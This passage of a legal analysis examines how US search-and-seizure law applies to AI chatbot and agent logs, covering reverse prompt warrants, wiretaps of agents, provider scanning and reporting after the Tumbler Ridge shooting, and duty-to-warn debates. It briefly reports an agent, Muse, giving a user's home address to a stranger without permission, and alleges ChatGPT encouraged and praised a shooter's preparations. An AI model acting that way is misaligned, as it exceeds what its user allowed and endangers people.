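Companies that combine data across services pose a harder question than companies that log one kind of data. Alito raised the subject of combined data in a footnote to his *Chatrie* dissent. If a payment record is unprotected at the card issuer and an appointment record is unprotected at the clinic, it is not obvious why the two should gain protection when OpenAI holds them together.

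The Supreme Court's treatment of Google's Location History offers a partial answer. The Court described the log as a combination of signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites, GPS and IP addresses. Lower courts have generally refused to protect IP addresses on their own, but the justices judged the log as a whole and did not ask which parts police could have obtained without a warrant. The Court had also recognized an interest in compiled records in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), where it allowed the FBI to withhold a person's criminal history from journalists even though the separate entries were public in courthouses around the country. That was a freedom-of-information case, so it supports protecting compiled records but does not establish a Fourth Amendment right.

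The best counterexample is an ordinary card statement, which combines a month of dealings with dozens of shops, doctors and charities and is still unprotected under *Miller*. A user would have to argue that an agent log is different because it brings together records from businesses that have no dealings with each other, and adds the private messages that explain them. That is true of the tenant's errand but less true of a log that contains only purchases, and a court would probably protect the first more readily.

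### Other people's messages

The referral came from the tenant's doctor. While searching, the dot may also have opened an email in which her sister described her own illness. The sister never agreed to OpenAI's terms and may not know that Dots exist. If police later read that email in the tenant's log and use it against the sister, she probably won't be able to object.

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant cannot exclude evidence just because officers violated somebody else's rights. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working for the tax authorities took a banker's briefcase, and agents photographed the documents inside. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the resulting evidence against one of the bank's customers because the briefcase was not his. Federal courts generally hold that the sender of a letter or email loses any expectation of privacy in it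 once it arrives. *Chatrie* does little to change this, because the sister wanted the recipient to read her message.

Some state constitutions give senders more protection. In *State v. Hinton* (2014), police had read and answered incoming texts on a phone they had seized from a suspected drug dealer. Washington's highest court held that a man who had sent some of those texts kept a privacy interest in them under the state constitution. A sender in Washington could argue that the same reasoning covers an agent log.

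The Stored Communications Act provides for notice to the subscriber whose account is at issue, so the sister would not learn of the demand even when the tenant did. She could try to sue as an "other person aggrieved" by a violation, but only if she found out about it and the provider or agency had broken the Act. The best protection for her and others who will never appear in court is a narrow warrant, in which the judge limits the search to one errand or requires officers to set unrelated correspondence aside.

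Muse raises a different form of the problem because it can deal directly with strangers. TechSpot reported that Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over. The stranger's side of such an exchange ends up in Meta's records. The stranger is free to give the address to police, but because the agent disclosed it against the user's wishes, it would be a stretch to say that the user knowingly exposed it, or that the leak opened the rest of her log to police.

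### Watching an agent as it works

To monitor an agent's task as it happens, rather than obtain existing records, the government generally needs an order under the Wiretap Act, the 1968 statute on intercepting communications, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986. Most courts hold that an interception must take place during transmission, so copying a saved log does not count.

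A wiretap order is harder to get than a warrant. Investigators must show probable cause and that ordinary methods have failed, are too dangerous or are unlikely to work. They must avoid recording irrelevant communications, and the order lasts no more than 30 days unless a judge extends it. A pen register order lets the government monitor only non-content information, such as the times and addresses of messages, in real time. To get one, the government only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant.

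When an agent works around the clock, there is little difference between a stored log and a live one. An investigator could get new entries every few minutes and call each one stored. New Jersey's highest court rejected a similar plan in *Facebook, Inc. v. State* (2023), where police wanted to use warrants for stored data to get the contents of two accounts every 15 minutes for 30 days. The court found this to be the functional equivalent of a wiretap and required a wiretap order. Courts elsewhere are free to disagree, but the reasoning fits an agent log well because the provider saves each step almost as soon as the agent takes it.

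The Wiretap Act's exclusionary rule covers phone calls and spoken conversations but not electronic communications. If Muse telephoned the clinic and police unlawfully recorded the call, the user could have the recording excluded under the statute. If a dot booked the same appointment through the website and police unlawfully intercepted the booking, she would need to prove a constitutional violation to have it excluded.

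### Whether an agent could be ordered to report on its user

The closest precedent is *Company v. United States*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case about an in-car system that connected drivers to an operator for directions or emergency help. The company could also use the system to listen inside a stolen car. The FBI obtained orders requiring the company to use this feature so that agents could hear suspects talking. The company complied with the first 30-day order and resisted the next.

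The court first held that the Wiretap Act's duty to provide technical assistance, which applies to communications providers, landlords, custodians and any "other person", covered the company. But the assistance must involve "a minimum of interference" with the service, and here eavesdropping disabled it. While the FBI was listening, a driver who pressed the emergency button would not have reached the company in the usual way. Two of the three judges found that this was too much interference. The dissenting judge thought the Act required only that the FBI cause no more disruption than the interception needed.

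The decision offers little protection for an AI agent's activity. OpenAI could presumably send investigators a copy of each step while the agent continued to book appointments normally, so the objection that succeeded in 2003 would fail. The holding that a company can be made to help would remain. A provider would have a stronger objection if its system could not produce a live copy without new software, but that objection would depend on the law about orders to redesign a product.

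An order to pass on what the agent does anyway also differs from an order to make it do something new. Investigators might want a dot to open folders it had no reason to open, or to ask the tenant where she was on Tuesday. The Wiretap Act authorizes the government to acquire communications, but nothing in it clearly authorizes the government to order a company to start them.

Questioning the tenant might still survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, because police may use informants without a warrant (*Hoffa*). Searching her files would be much harder to defend. In *Gouled v. United States* (1921), an acquaintance acting for Army intelligence visited a suspect under the pretense of friendship and secretly took papers from his office. The Supreme Court held that this was an unreasonable search, even though the suspect had let the visitor in. A user who connects her inbox to an agent similarly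 gives it access, but only to work for her.

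## Warrants that start from a prompt and look for a person

An ordinary warrant to an AI provider names an account and requires the company to hand over what is in it. A reverse warrant describes something connected with a crime and requires the company to identify the accounts that match. Police use one when they have a clue but no named suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) identifies two established kinds: geofence warrants, like the one in *Chatrie*, and keyword warrants to search engines. Chatbots make a third kind possible, which Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant.

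| Warrant | What police start with | What the company looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A known account | That account's records |
| Geofence | A place and a time | Phones that were there |
| Keyword | A search term and a period | Users who searched for it |
| Reverse prompt | A prompt, an answer or both | Users whose chats contain it |

In all four cases the company's staff conduct the search, but on the government's orders, so it is not a private search.

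### The Maine warrant

By 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had long been trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. Agents knew him only by a username. While chatting online with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In another exchange ChatGPT had written him a sample of a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. Neither exchange was related to the alleged crimes.

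In September 2025 federal prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify this user. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified him by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which he had entered "on about April 18, 2025", and by ChatGPT's answers. It covered his names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that April. It also covered payment data and details of his other conversations, according to Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, revealed the warrant after a court in Maine unsealed it.

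Agents may not have identified him from the spreadsheet. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that they worked out who he was from remarks he made to the undercover agent about where he had lived, a favorite restaurant, his work for a military base and being too overweight to enlist. Military recruiters confirmed the last detail. Gizmodo also reported that the agency had not asked OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was, but that is hard to reconcile with a demand for names and credentials.

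Pfefferkorn criticizes reverse warrants but thought this one was probably acceptable, as did the digital rights attorney Jen Lynch. The affidavit gave ample reason to connect this user with the sites before anyone approached OpenAI. A false match was also very unlikely, because the account had to contain a specific prompt and two long, specific answers. The answers probably did more than the prompt to rule out other people. Many *Star Trek* fans might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a chatbot normally words its answer differently each time, so two users are unlikely to get the same long answer.

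It is debatable whether this was a reverse warrant in any troubling sense. Agents had a suspect and lacked only his name, as they often do when someone sends threats from an anonymous email account. The warrant's request for his other conversations deserves more scrutiny than it got, because identifying an account precisely does not limit how much police take from it.

### How many accounts one prompt can match

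Most investigators will not have a suspect who reveals his prompts. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and one in a million has asked how long a certain poison stays detectable in the body. A search for that question would match 1,000 accounts. If one of them belongs to a poisoner and police know nothing else about the users, each account has a 0.1 percent chance of being the poisoner's. The other 999 people may have been writing a novel, studying toxicology or worrying about a dog. The 0.1 percent figure also assumes that the poisoner asked this chatbot. If there is only a 50 percent chance of that, the figure falls to 0.05 percent.

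If police also limit the request to a metropolitan area with one in 200 of the service's users, the 1,000 matches drop to about five, and each has a 20 percent chance of being the person sought. Some real keyword warrants have been that narrow. In *Seymour*, the Colorado arson case, police got information about five IP addresses linked to searches for the house in the two weeks before the fire. Few people look up an ordinary house, but EFF warns that a keyword warrant could equally name a well-known politician or a busy street.

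Prompts would be harder to search for than street addresses, because people phrase the same question in many different ways. A request for one exact sentence would miss most versions of the question, so investigators would be tempted to ask for every conversation on a topic. When Google's staff respond to a keyword warrant, they already return longer queries that contain the specified words. An AI provider could go further and use a model to sort conversations by meaning, much as automated safety checks do now. That kind of warrant would identify far more people, and the provider's software would in effect determine who counted as a match.

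OpenAI has not explained how well it can search its logs. Pfefferkorn reasons that if the company could find one account from a prompt and its answer, it can probably list every account that entered a given prompt. Handing over such a list would breach OpenAI's policy, which requires agencies to identify the account unambiguously, but that policy does not bind judges.

### Whether the whole database is the place searched

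A warrant must describe the place to be searched, and courts disagree about what that place is when a company runs a query across all its users. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), postal inspectors investigating the robbery of a mail carrier had used a geofence warrant covering one hour and about 98,000 square meters. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants are general warrants and so can never be valid. It accepted that the results might be narrow but held that the search was too broad, because Google had to look through the records of all 592 million users who had turned on Location History to find the few phones near the robbery. The court still allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

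On this reasoning, even the Maine warrant looks invalid, because OpenAI presumably had to check a huge number of strangers' conversations to find one about Sherlock Holmes. A court could try to distinguish the Maine warrant because it described one man by his own words, whereas the Fifth Circuit objected mainly that geofence warrants never specify a user to be identified.

Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, called the ruling "basically bananas". He argues that the scope of a search depends on what the query is set to find, not on how much data it passes over. Otherwise a company's records would become immune to any warrant once it had enough customers. He relies on *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which agents hid a tracking device in a container. Nobody could know in advance where the container would go, but the Supreme Court said a warrant could describe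 the object, the circumstances and the length of the surveillance. Kerr adds that *Carpenter* required police to get warrants for phone location records, which are also stored in enormous databases. That requirement would have been pointless if the size of a database ruled out a warrant.

Colorado's highest court had taken a similar view in *Seymour*. It acknowledged that, in a broad technological sense, the place searched was Google's entire database, but found this reasonable because the search terms made the intrusion much smaller. In *Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania case, the justices who joined the lead opinion were less than a majority of the court. They did not address this point because they found that users had no privacy interest in ordinary, unprotected searches.

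*Chatrie* contains a small hint in favor of Kerr's approach. When Justice Kagan explained how specific a warrant must be, she cited *Karo* and the pages of Kerr's brief arguing that a sufficiently narrow geofence warrant is valid. The hint should not carry much weight, because the Supreme Court expressly left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court. Kerr's argument about databases is still stronger, because the Fifth Circuit's rule would threaten many routine digital warrants. But his approach supports only narrowly filtered warrants, so it would do little to justify a request for every conversation about poison.

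### Probable cause for the list or for each person

A 0.1 percent chance seems far short of probable cause, but whether it rules out a warrant depends on what has to be probable. In *Chatrie*, Kagan described the test as a fair probability that the place searched holds the materials sought and that they will help to catch or convict a criminal. Under that test, police in the poisoning example might need to show only that the poisoner's conversation is probably among the 1,000. Kerr considers it irrelevant that police do not yet have a suspect. In *Zurcher*, for instance, officers searched the student newspaper's photographs because they did not know who the violent demonstrators were.

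The opposing argument starts from *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender for drugs, and they searched the customers too. The Supreme Court held that searching a person requires probable cause specific to that person, and that being in the bar was not enough. The *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, applies this principle to reverse warrants and names AI chatbots as a likely next target. If every chat log is its owner's private record, a warrant that returns 1,000 matches involves 1,000 searches, and police lack probable cause for almost all of them.

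*Chatrie* strengthens the comparison with the bar's customers. The Court recognized that each user has their own privacy interest in records on Google's servers, which makes it harder to treat a company's database as a single place that belongs to the company. The photographs in *Zurcher* belonged to the newspaper and showed people in public. A conversation about poison is private and usually innocent, and most of these users are connected to the crime only by an interest in the same subject.

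Whichever test applies, police need some reason to think that the offender used the service. In *Chatrie*, cameras showed the robber apparently talking on a phone, and in Maine the suspect told an agent what he had typed. A detective who only assumes that a poisoner would consult a chatbot has much weaker grounds for a warrant. But that assumption will become more plausible as more people use chatbots, so this requirement may restrain police less over time.

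The academics also warned that one reverse search can lead to another. Police might use location data to place someone at a scene, follow that person on camera footage, and then search other people's images for an object seen in the footage. Searches of prompts could be part of such a series. Police might identify the accounts near a burglary and then ask an AI provider which of those people had recently asked about alarm systems, and each request could look modest by itself.

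### Who narrows the list

In *Chatrie*, Google released data in stages, first on 19 anonymous accounts, then on nine of them, and finally the names behind three. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the location data with what they knew about the crime. Kagan remarked that this explained very little about how they would choose.

Justice Jackson, in a concurrence joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant did not require the officers to succeed in narrowing the list and set no criteria for doing so. They first requested further data and account information for all 19 devices, and cut the number only because Google insisted. Jackson objected that a judge should decide whether there is probable cause to look more closely at a particular person, but here the officers decided,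 with only the company to check them. Even Kerr, who defended the first step, thought it was unclear whether the second was constitutional.

According to Lopez, two of the three people Google finally named apparently had nothing to do with the robbery. They had no criminal case in which to object to the search, and Chatrie could not object for them.

Police could meet Jackson's objection by returning to the judge before each step. The Congressional Research Service notes that a county detective in Minnesota did something like this, obtaining a second warrant before Google revealed any names. But withholding names protects people less when the records are conversations rather than short location trails, because someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter may give their name, employer and diagnosis in the first sentence. An AI provider that handed over 1,000 "anonymous" chats would identify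 many of the users. Reporting only the number of matches first would reveal much less, and would show the judge how broad the request was.

The Fourth Circuit must now decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was valid at each step. Law professors and a former federal magistrate judge have urged it to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). By October 20, 2026, the court had scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), but no ruling has been reported. The court could avoid the issue by relying on the good-faith exception, and Lopez thinks the government is fairly certain to win on that ground.

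### Whether the Stored Communications Act authorizes reverse searches

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that the Act probably does not authorize reverse searches at all. His argument does not depend on the Constitution. He proposes that Congress ban these searches by default and permit only specific kinds, starting with geofence warrants alone, so a search by prompt would remain illegal.

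The wording of the Act offers some support. Section 2703(c) covers records "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of such service", which most naturally describes a customer the government has already singled out. But in federal statutes the singular generally includes the plural, and someone whose name police do not know is still a customer. Some courts have also cited section 2703 as authority for particular geofence warrants.

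If Ohm is right, the argument would be more useful to AI providers than to defendants. The Act does not let defendants exclude evidence, but a provider could ask a judge to cancel the warrant before disclosing anything, which would protect every user on the list.

### The precedent of geofence warrants

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and by 2021 geofence warrants made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Apple reported only 36 in 2022. The Congressional Research Service attributes Google's central role in these warrants largely to its huge store of location records. AI providers' chat logs are a similar store, and there is no obvious technical barrier to the same growth in warrants that search them for a prompt.

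Judges also signed warrants that Google considered too broad. According to Lopez, Google objected to 3,000 such geofence warrants, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. This suggests that many of the requests were not very important to the investigations, and that a company willing to object can stop a large share of them. It is unknown whether OpenAI would object as often. Pfefferkorn asks, for example, what it would do with a warrant for prompts about protests or abortion, particularly if a secrecy order kept users from objecting themselves.

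No second reverse prompt warrant has become public since the one in Maine. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), expects "a lot more warrants" like Maine's. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that police are not using such warrants, because courts often keep warrants secret during an investigation. The Maine warrant became public only when a court unsealed it, and Gizmodo reported soon afterward that it appeared to have been sealed again.

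## When the provider reads conversations and reports them itself

The Fourth Amendment usually does not apply when an AI provider scans conversations to enforce its own rules and then reports one to the police. By contrast, a provider that answers a reverse warrant is searching on the government's behalf. When the provider reports a conversation itself, no judge reviews the decision to report, and the user may first learn of it when officers arrive at the door.

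### The private-search rule

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees followed a company policy on insurance claims and opened a package that a forklift had damaged. They found plastic bags of white powder in a tube inside, put the bags back and called federal drug agents. An agent took the bags out again without a warrant and tested a trace of the powder, which turned out to be cocaine.

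The Supreme Court held that the agent's look inside the package was not a search, because he could learn almost nothing from it that the employees had not already told him. His test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and the Court found no legitimate privacy interest in that. Officers may therefore repeat a private search without a warrant, but they generally need one to go further.

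If an OpenAI employee reads a threatening conversation and sends it to the police, officers can read it too, but they need legal process to get the rest of the account. If the company sends a year of chats but its reviewer read only one of them, officers who open the others are probably conducting their own search.

### When a company acts for the government

A company's search falls under the Fourth Amendment if the company acts as the government's instrument. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company searched to help the police or for its own purposes. In *Rosenow*, the same court found that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own business reasons, even though the law required them to report any child abuse they found.

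The government can turn a company into its agent without ordering a search. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railroads to give workers certain breath and urine tests. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered these optional tests because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it favored them and wanted to share the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

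Two appeals-court rulings on child abuse images address what happens after a company makes a report. Both involved hash matching, in which software computes a short code for each file and compares it with the codes of known images. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had gone beyond AOL's search. Ackerman still eventually lost under the good-faith exception.

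In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software used hashes to match four of a user's email attachments with images that Google employees had seen before. Nobody at Google opened the attachments, but a police officer did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a search because the officer learned exactly what the images showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled the other way, reasoning that a hash match makes a file's content virtually certain.

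The reasoning in *Wilson* is easier to apply to a picture than to a conversation that an AI model has read. A hash match reveals nothing new about a file, but a model can summarize a chat in detail. If a provider sent police a conversation that only its software had examined, prosecutors could cite *Smith v. Maryland*, where the Supreme Court treated automatic equipment like a human operator. A defendant could answer that, under *Wilson*, a machine's label does not entitle an officer to read the content it describes. Human review before a report avoids the problem, but it means a stranger reads the chat.

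### How providers scan and what they report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools, including hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, look for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited number of cases that may involve serious harm.

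Uploaded files go through a separate check. OpenAI said in a 2024 disclosure to European regulators that it compares every image and video uploaded to its consumer services with hashes of known abuse material, and also runs classifiers made by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. A classifier estimates what an image shows, so it can detect material that nobody has cataloged.

Most reports that these companies send out concern children. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period (Anthropic, 2026). Of those, 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned other dangers such as grooming or trafficking. These categories add up to slightly less than the total.

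The number of reports can exceed the number of offenders. OpenAI says that it may file several reports on one user or one image, and that its totals include follow-up reports. NCMEC reviews the reports it receives and passes them to police.

So about 84 percent of Anthropic's reports began with the technique that the appeals courts disagree about. An officer in California should get a warrant before opening a matched file that no Anthropic employee has viewed, while an officer in Texas may not need one. Even the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' reasoning gives less support for a warrantless search when only a classifier has flagged an image, because no one has seen the image before and the software could be wrong.

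### What the law requires, allows and forbids

Federal law requires providers to report in a narrow set of cases and generally bans them from disclosing content, with several exceptions. The ban comes from section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, so the last four rows of this table apply only if the Act covers chatbots.

| What the company has found | Disclosure of content to US authorities |
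|---|---|
| Apparent child sexual abuse material or, since 2024, child trafficking or enticement | Required, through NCMEC, once the company knows of it |
| An emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | Allowed, if the company believes in good faith that it cannot wait |
| Apparent evidence of a crime, obtained inadvertently | Allowed, to law enforcement |
| Content that the user has agreed the company may disclose | Allowed |
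| Violent talk found by deliberate scanning, with no emergency and no consent | Generally forbidden |

A large platform that knowingly fails to make a required child-safety report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure. Federal law imposes no similar duty to report a planned shooting, though the emergency exception permits a company to call the police.

The word "inadvertently" is a problem for AI providers, because a company that scans every conversation for signs of violence does not find them by accident. To report them, it would have to rely on an emergency or on the user's consent. OpenAI could argue that users consented by accepting the reporting clause in its privacy policy, but people can dispute how much anyone agrees to by accepting a long policy.

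Police can also request emergency disclosures. An agency that asks OpenAI for one must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated whether to act on the posts, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The company later said reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold at the time.

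Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the information to the police.

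The Journal's report prompted anger in Canada, and federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. In a letter two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Sam Altman later apologized to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

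OpenAI's admission that it would now report the account is damaging, but it does not show that the June 2025 decision was unreasonable, because reviewers had to judge the conversations without knowing what would happen eight months later. If they honestly saw no emergency, the Stored Communications Act may have barred them from disclosing the chats. The Act's emergency exception also covers only disclosures to a "governmental entity", defined as a US federal, state or local agency, so it does not clearly authorize sending content directly to Canadian police.

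#### When the companies now call the police

OpenAI's published rule has become firmer. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism). By April 2026 the wording had changed to "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer users at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy (CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*).

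OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That is more than the number of government demands for content it received in the whole first half of the year. The company plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell how many of the referred users were dangerous.

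Anthropic has been less specific. Its transparency page lists warnings, suspensions and bans as examples of enforcement. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two cases in six weeks in which the company went to the police on its own initiative, and finds no published threshold for either. In one, a San Francisco user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

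The other case began on September 26, 2026, when a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office. If she had written this in a paper diary, normally nobody else would have seen it, but Anthropic reported the conversation and deputies arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, and TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* draws on the arrest report.

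#### The lawsuits in California

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in federal court in California, where the company is based. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims against the company and Altman. The province of British Columbia then filed its own suit, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter.

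OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In filings quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), it said the shooting involved local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The list suggests a second defense, that other institutions also had chances to prevent the attack.

On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the company said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's description of how the chatbot behaved. But if the refusals continued on the second account, it is unclear why so many of them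 did not lead the company to find it.

#### The order to unseal the chats

OpenAI and Altman also tried to keep the shooter's chat logs out of the public court file. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them on December 3, 2026. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found no compelling reason for secrecy that outweighed the public's right of access, and thought a blanket request especially inappropriate when the press had already revealed many of the conversations. She set December 8 for their release.

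Corley allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI had also cited Canadian privacy law and the ongoing police investigation. But the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and no person or institution in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

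The shooter could not assert a privacy interest in her chats, and the company arguing for their privacy was also the defendant they might embarrass. A judge has good reason to discount privacy arguments from such a defendant. The same arrangement would be more worrying with a living user, because a provider might defend the user's privacy only when that helped its own case.

Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act may therefore not cover chatbots, though she was deciding only whether OpenAI had justified secrecy. If later courts hold that the Act does not apply, its ban on voluntary disclosure will not apply either. OpenAI could then report non-urgent suspicions without needing an exception, and it could no longer cite the Act as a reason for having stayed silent.

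### Whether providers should have a duty to warn

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

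OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It makes a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defense looks easier to make in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where employees had read the conversations and discussed them months in advance.

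The plaintiffs in both disputes also blame the chatbot's responses. The Florida suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and Mother Jones reported that it praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for these responses without deciding that a company must report its users' conversations.

People who favor a duty to warn can point out that the provider may be the only one who knows of the danger. OpenAI's reviewers could see Van Rootselaar's chats when her neighbors could not, and calling the police would have taken the company little effort. A voluntary policy also lets executives set the threshold for reporting. They can change it at any time and may worry about how reports will affect the business, whereas a legal duty would at least have a public definition.

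Opponents warn that a duty to report would turn private scanning into a government search. That objection is weak against a law requiring companies to pass on threats their staff have already judged serious. The child-abuse statute works similarly, and courts have generally not treated the companies it covers as government agents. The objection is much stronger against a duty to look for threats. A negligence rule covering what a company *should* have known falls between the two, because it would pressure providers to scan everything without ordering them to. *Skinner* suggests that such pressure can matter, although a court might say that a company trying to avoid lawsuits is serving its own interests.

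Even if scanning became a government search, prosecutors would usually lose evidence at trial as a result, which matters less to someone who mainly wants officers to arrive before a shooting. A reporting duty based on actual knowledge has a different flaw, because a company could avoid it by reading fewer conversations.

Reporting users to the police could deter people from seeking help even where it is constitutional. People who have violent thoughts and do not want to act on them may tell a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. If they expect to be reported, some will stop, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. OpenAI has also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. A visit from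 armed officers can also endanger a user in a mental health crisis.

Research on therapy offers some evidence for this worry. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states with different laws and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5 percent, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is a single statistical estimate, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a therapist. A would-be attacker who stops using ChatGPT no longer gets its encouragement to seek help but also, if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right, loses a source of practical advice for an attack.

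Mistakes are certain at this scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals, so roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. Those bans covered every kind of violation, and reviewers presumably take more care before calling the police. But an appeal can restore a banned account and can't undo a police visit.

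## Intelligence collection, purchased data and analysis by AI

US intelligence agencies can obtain a foreigner's AI conversations without showing a judge probable cause about that person. The main law that allows this, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lapsed in June 2026, but agencies can keep using it until March 2027 under an existing court approval. They can also demand some account records with a national security letter, or buy data on the open market.

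### Targets and directives under Section 702

To get a traditional FISA order, which resembles a warrant, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court normally sits in secret. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court approves general procedures once a year and the agencies choose the individual targets. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), a target must be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have or communicate foreign intelligence. US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are.

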